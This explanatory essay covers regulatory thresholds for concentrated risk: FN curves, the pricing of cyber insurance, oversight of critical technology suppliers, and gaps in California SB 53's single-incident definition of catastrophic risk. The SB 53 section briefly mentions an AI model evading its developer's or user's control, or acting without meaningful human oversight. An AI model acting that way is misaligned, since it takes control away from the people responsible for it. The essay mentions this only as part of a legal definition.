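Safety regulators often use a *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve. It plots how often accidents kill at least N people, for each N, on logarithmic scales. The regulator draws a straight limit line and treats a site as unacceptable if its curve crosses the line at any point.

The slope of the line determines how the regulator treats large accidents. With a slope of −1, accidents with at least ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes may contribute the same number of expected deaths. With a slope of −2, they must be 100 times as rare, and each range may contribute only a tenth as many expected deaths as the range below it. Rheinberger and Treich note that a line steeper than −1 implies catastrophe aversion.

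In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people be judged intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 per year. Analysts often extend this single point into a line with a slope of −1 on a log-log graph of accident frequency against number of deaths. The Dutch guide value for hazardous sites had a slope of −2.

| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended at slope −1 | Dutch guide value, slope −2 |
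|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The British and Dutch figures have different legal meanings. The British figure is the limit above which a risk is intolerable, and companies below it must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch figure was guidance that local authorities could depart from if they gave reasons. Since January 2024, Dutch planning law has relied mainly on "attention areas" around hazardous sites, where authorities must consider fires, explosions and toxic gas.

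Suppose each failure in systems A and B is a death, and each death in A is a separate accident. If the British line is extended down to one death, both systems exceed its limit by a factor of 10,000. A exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of 100,000, and B exceeds it by a factor of a billion.

A steep line can reject one site and allow another that kills more people on average. A plant with a 1 in 5 million annual chance of killing 100 people would fail the Dutch test. A plant with a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of killing ten would pass, although its expected deaths are 2.5 times as high. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this result and treats A and B identically, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed value per life. The US Environmental Protection Agency used about $8 million when Rheinberger and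 Treich wrote.

They also describe a compromise that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected number of deaths. With three standard deviations added, A scores about 130 and B about 3,085. But choosing three is as much a value judgment as choosing the slope.

Regulators usually draw these curves for one site at a time, which leaves out links between sites. A hundred plants could each stay within the limit even if they all relied on the same defective valve.

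### Cyber insurance

Insurers have particular reason to separate the two kinds of loss, because a system-wide failure can bankrupt them. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) divides cyber losses into three types. *Idiosyncratic* losses occur independently, such as those from an employee's mistake at one firm. *Systematic* losses come from a common cause, such as a flaw in software that many firms use. *Systemic* losses come from cascades, such as a computer worm that spreads between firms, or from the way firms and attackers respond to each other.

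Pooling works only for idiosyncratic losses, and even then the premium must exceed the expected loss. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would have about a 50% chance of paying out more than it collected in a year, however many customers it had.

For systematic losses, the rate of incidents varies from year to year, so adding customers doesn't remove the risk. Awiszus and colleagues propose that the insurer buy financial assets to offset what it can and hold capital against the rest, using a measure such as expected shortfall. No financial asset tracks cyber losses closely enough to offset them fully.

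Estimating systemic losses requires a model of how incidents spread. In a *Hawkes process*, each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents. The propagation rate is the average number of incidents that each one directly triggers. This approach needs no map of the connections between firms, but it can't show which connection to cut. Epidemic models can, because they track an infection from firm to firm, but they quickly become hard to solve as the number of firms grows. An exact model of only 20 firms that can be reinfected has more than a million equations, so analysts rely on simulation or approximation.

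There is little data on any of the three types, and old records become less useful as attackers change their methods. An insurer also can't limit its exposure by region, as it can with earthquakes, because customers on different continents may run the same software.

Many insurers limit the cover they sell for system-wide failures. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks, and many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet. These exclusions protect insurers but leave customers with the losses. They also make the damage look more dispersed in insurers' claims records than it was.

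Under a public *backstop*, the government would pay losses above a set amount. The US Treasury asked for comments on the idea in 2022. If an insurer covered system B's losses up to 1,000 units and the government paid the rest, taxpayers would bear 90 of the 100 units of expected loss a year, although they would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100. Unless the government charged for this cover, customers would have less reason to avoid depending on the same supplier.

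### Oversight of critical technology suppliers

Financial regulators have started to supervise some shared suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial sector. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialist AI developers.

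In 2023, Britain gave its Treasury a similar power to designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' detailed rules followed in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby reported that commentators expected major cloud and AI providers to be among those designated.

These regimes address a problem that individual companies can't, because a bank knows its own suppliers but may not know that most of its competitors depend on the same ones. But they cover only finance, so they don't protect hospitals or airlines that use the same cloud services.

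British financial firms must also set an *impact tolerance* for each important service, which is the longest or most extensive disruption they consider tolerable, and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Each limit covers only one firm. If 1,000 firms each tolerated a day without payments, one supplier's outage could stop payments at all of them for 23 hours without breaching any firm's limit. Shelby is concerned that a limit on duration also misses an AI model that keeps running but whose answers get worse. Regulators could add a limit for the whole sector and have firms define how inaccurate a service must become before it counts as failed.

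### California's single-incident threshold

California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful AI models, builds concentration into the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes from "a single incident":

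- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill set the first threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis.

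The definition doesn't require an event to be rare or system-wide. An attack that injured 51 people would qualify even if it left every power line and hospital working. The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so two developers could disagree about whether the same estimate meets that standard.

Harm spread across many small incidents falls outside the definition, however large the total. If a model contributed to 1,000 separate incidents with ten deaths each, 10,000 people would die without any incident crossing the threshold. The law also doesn't define what counts as one incident. If the same faulty model harmed two patients at each of 40 hospitals in a week, a court could count one incident with 80 victims or 40 incidents with two victims each.

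Even a concentrated loss may not qualify. If a widely used model stopped working and businesses lost billions in sales, the model would have done none of the three things on the list. The lost sales might not count as property damage, although the law includes intangible property.

A narrow definition is defensible because ordinary liability law already covers many smaller harms, while a company may be unable to pay for a very large one. SB 53 also has a broader category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 15 days. It includes any loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. But it wouldn't cover a model that gave thousands of people slightly harmful medical advice while remaining under control.

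The legislature could close part of this gap by adding a threshold for the total harm one model causes in a year through the same fault. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to several of the law's definitions, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them.
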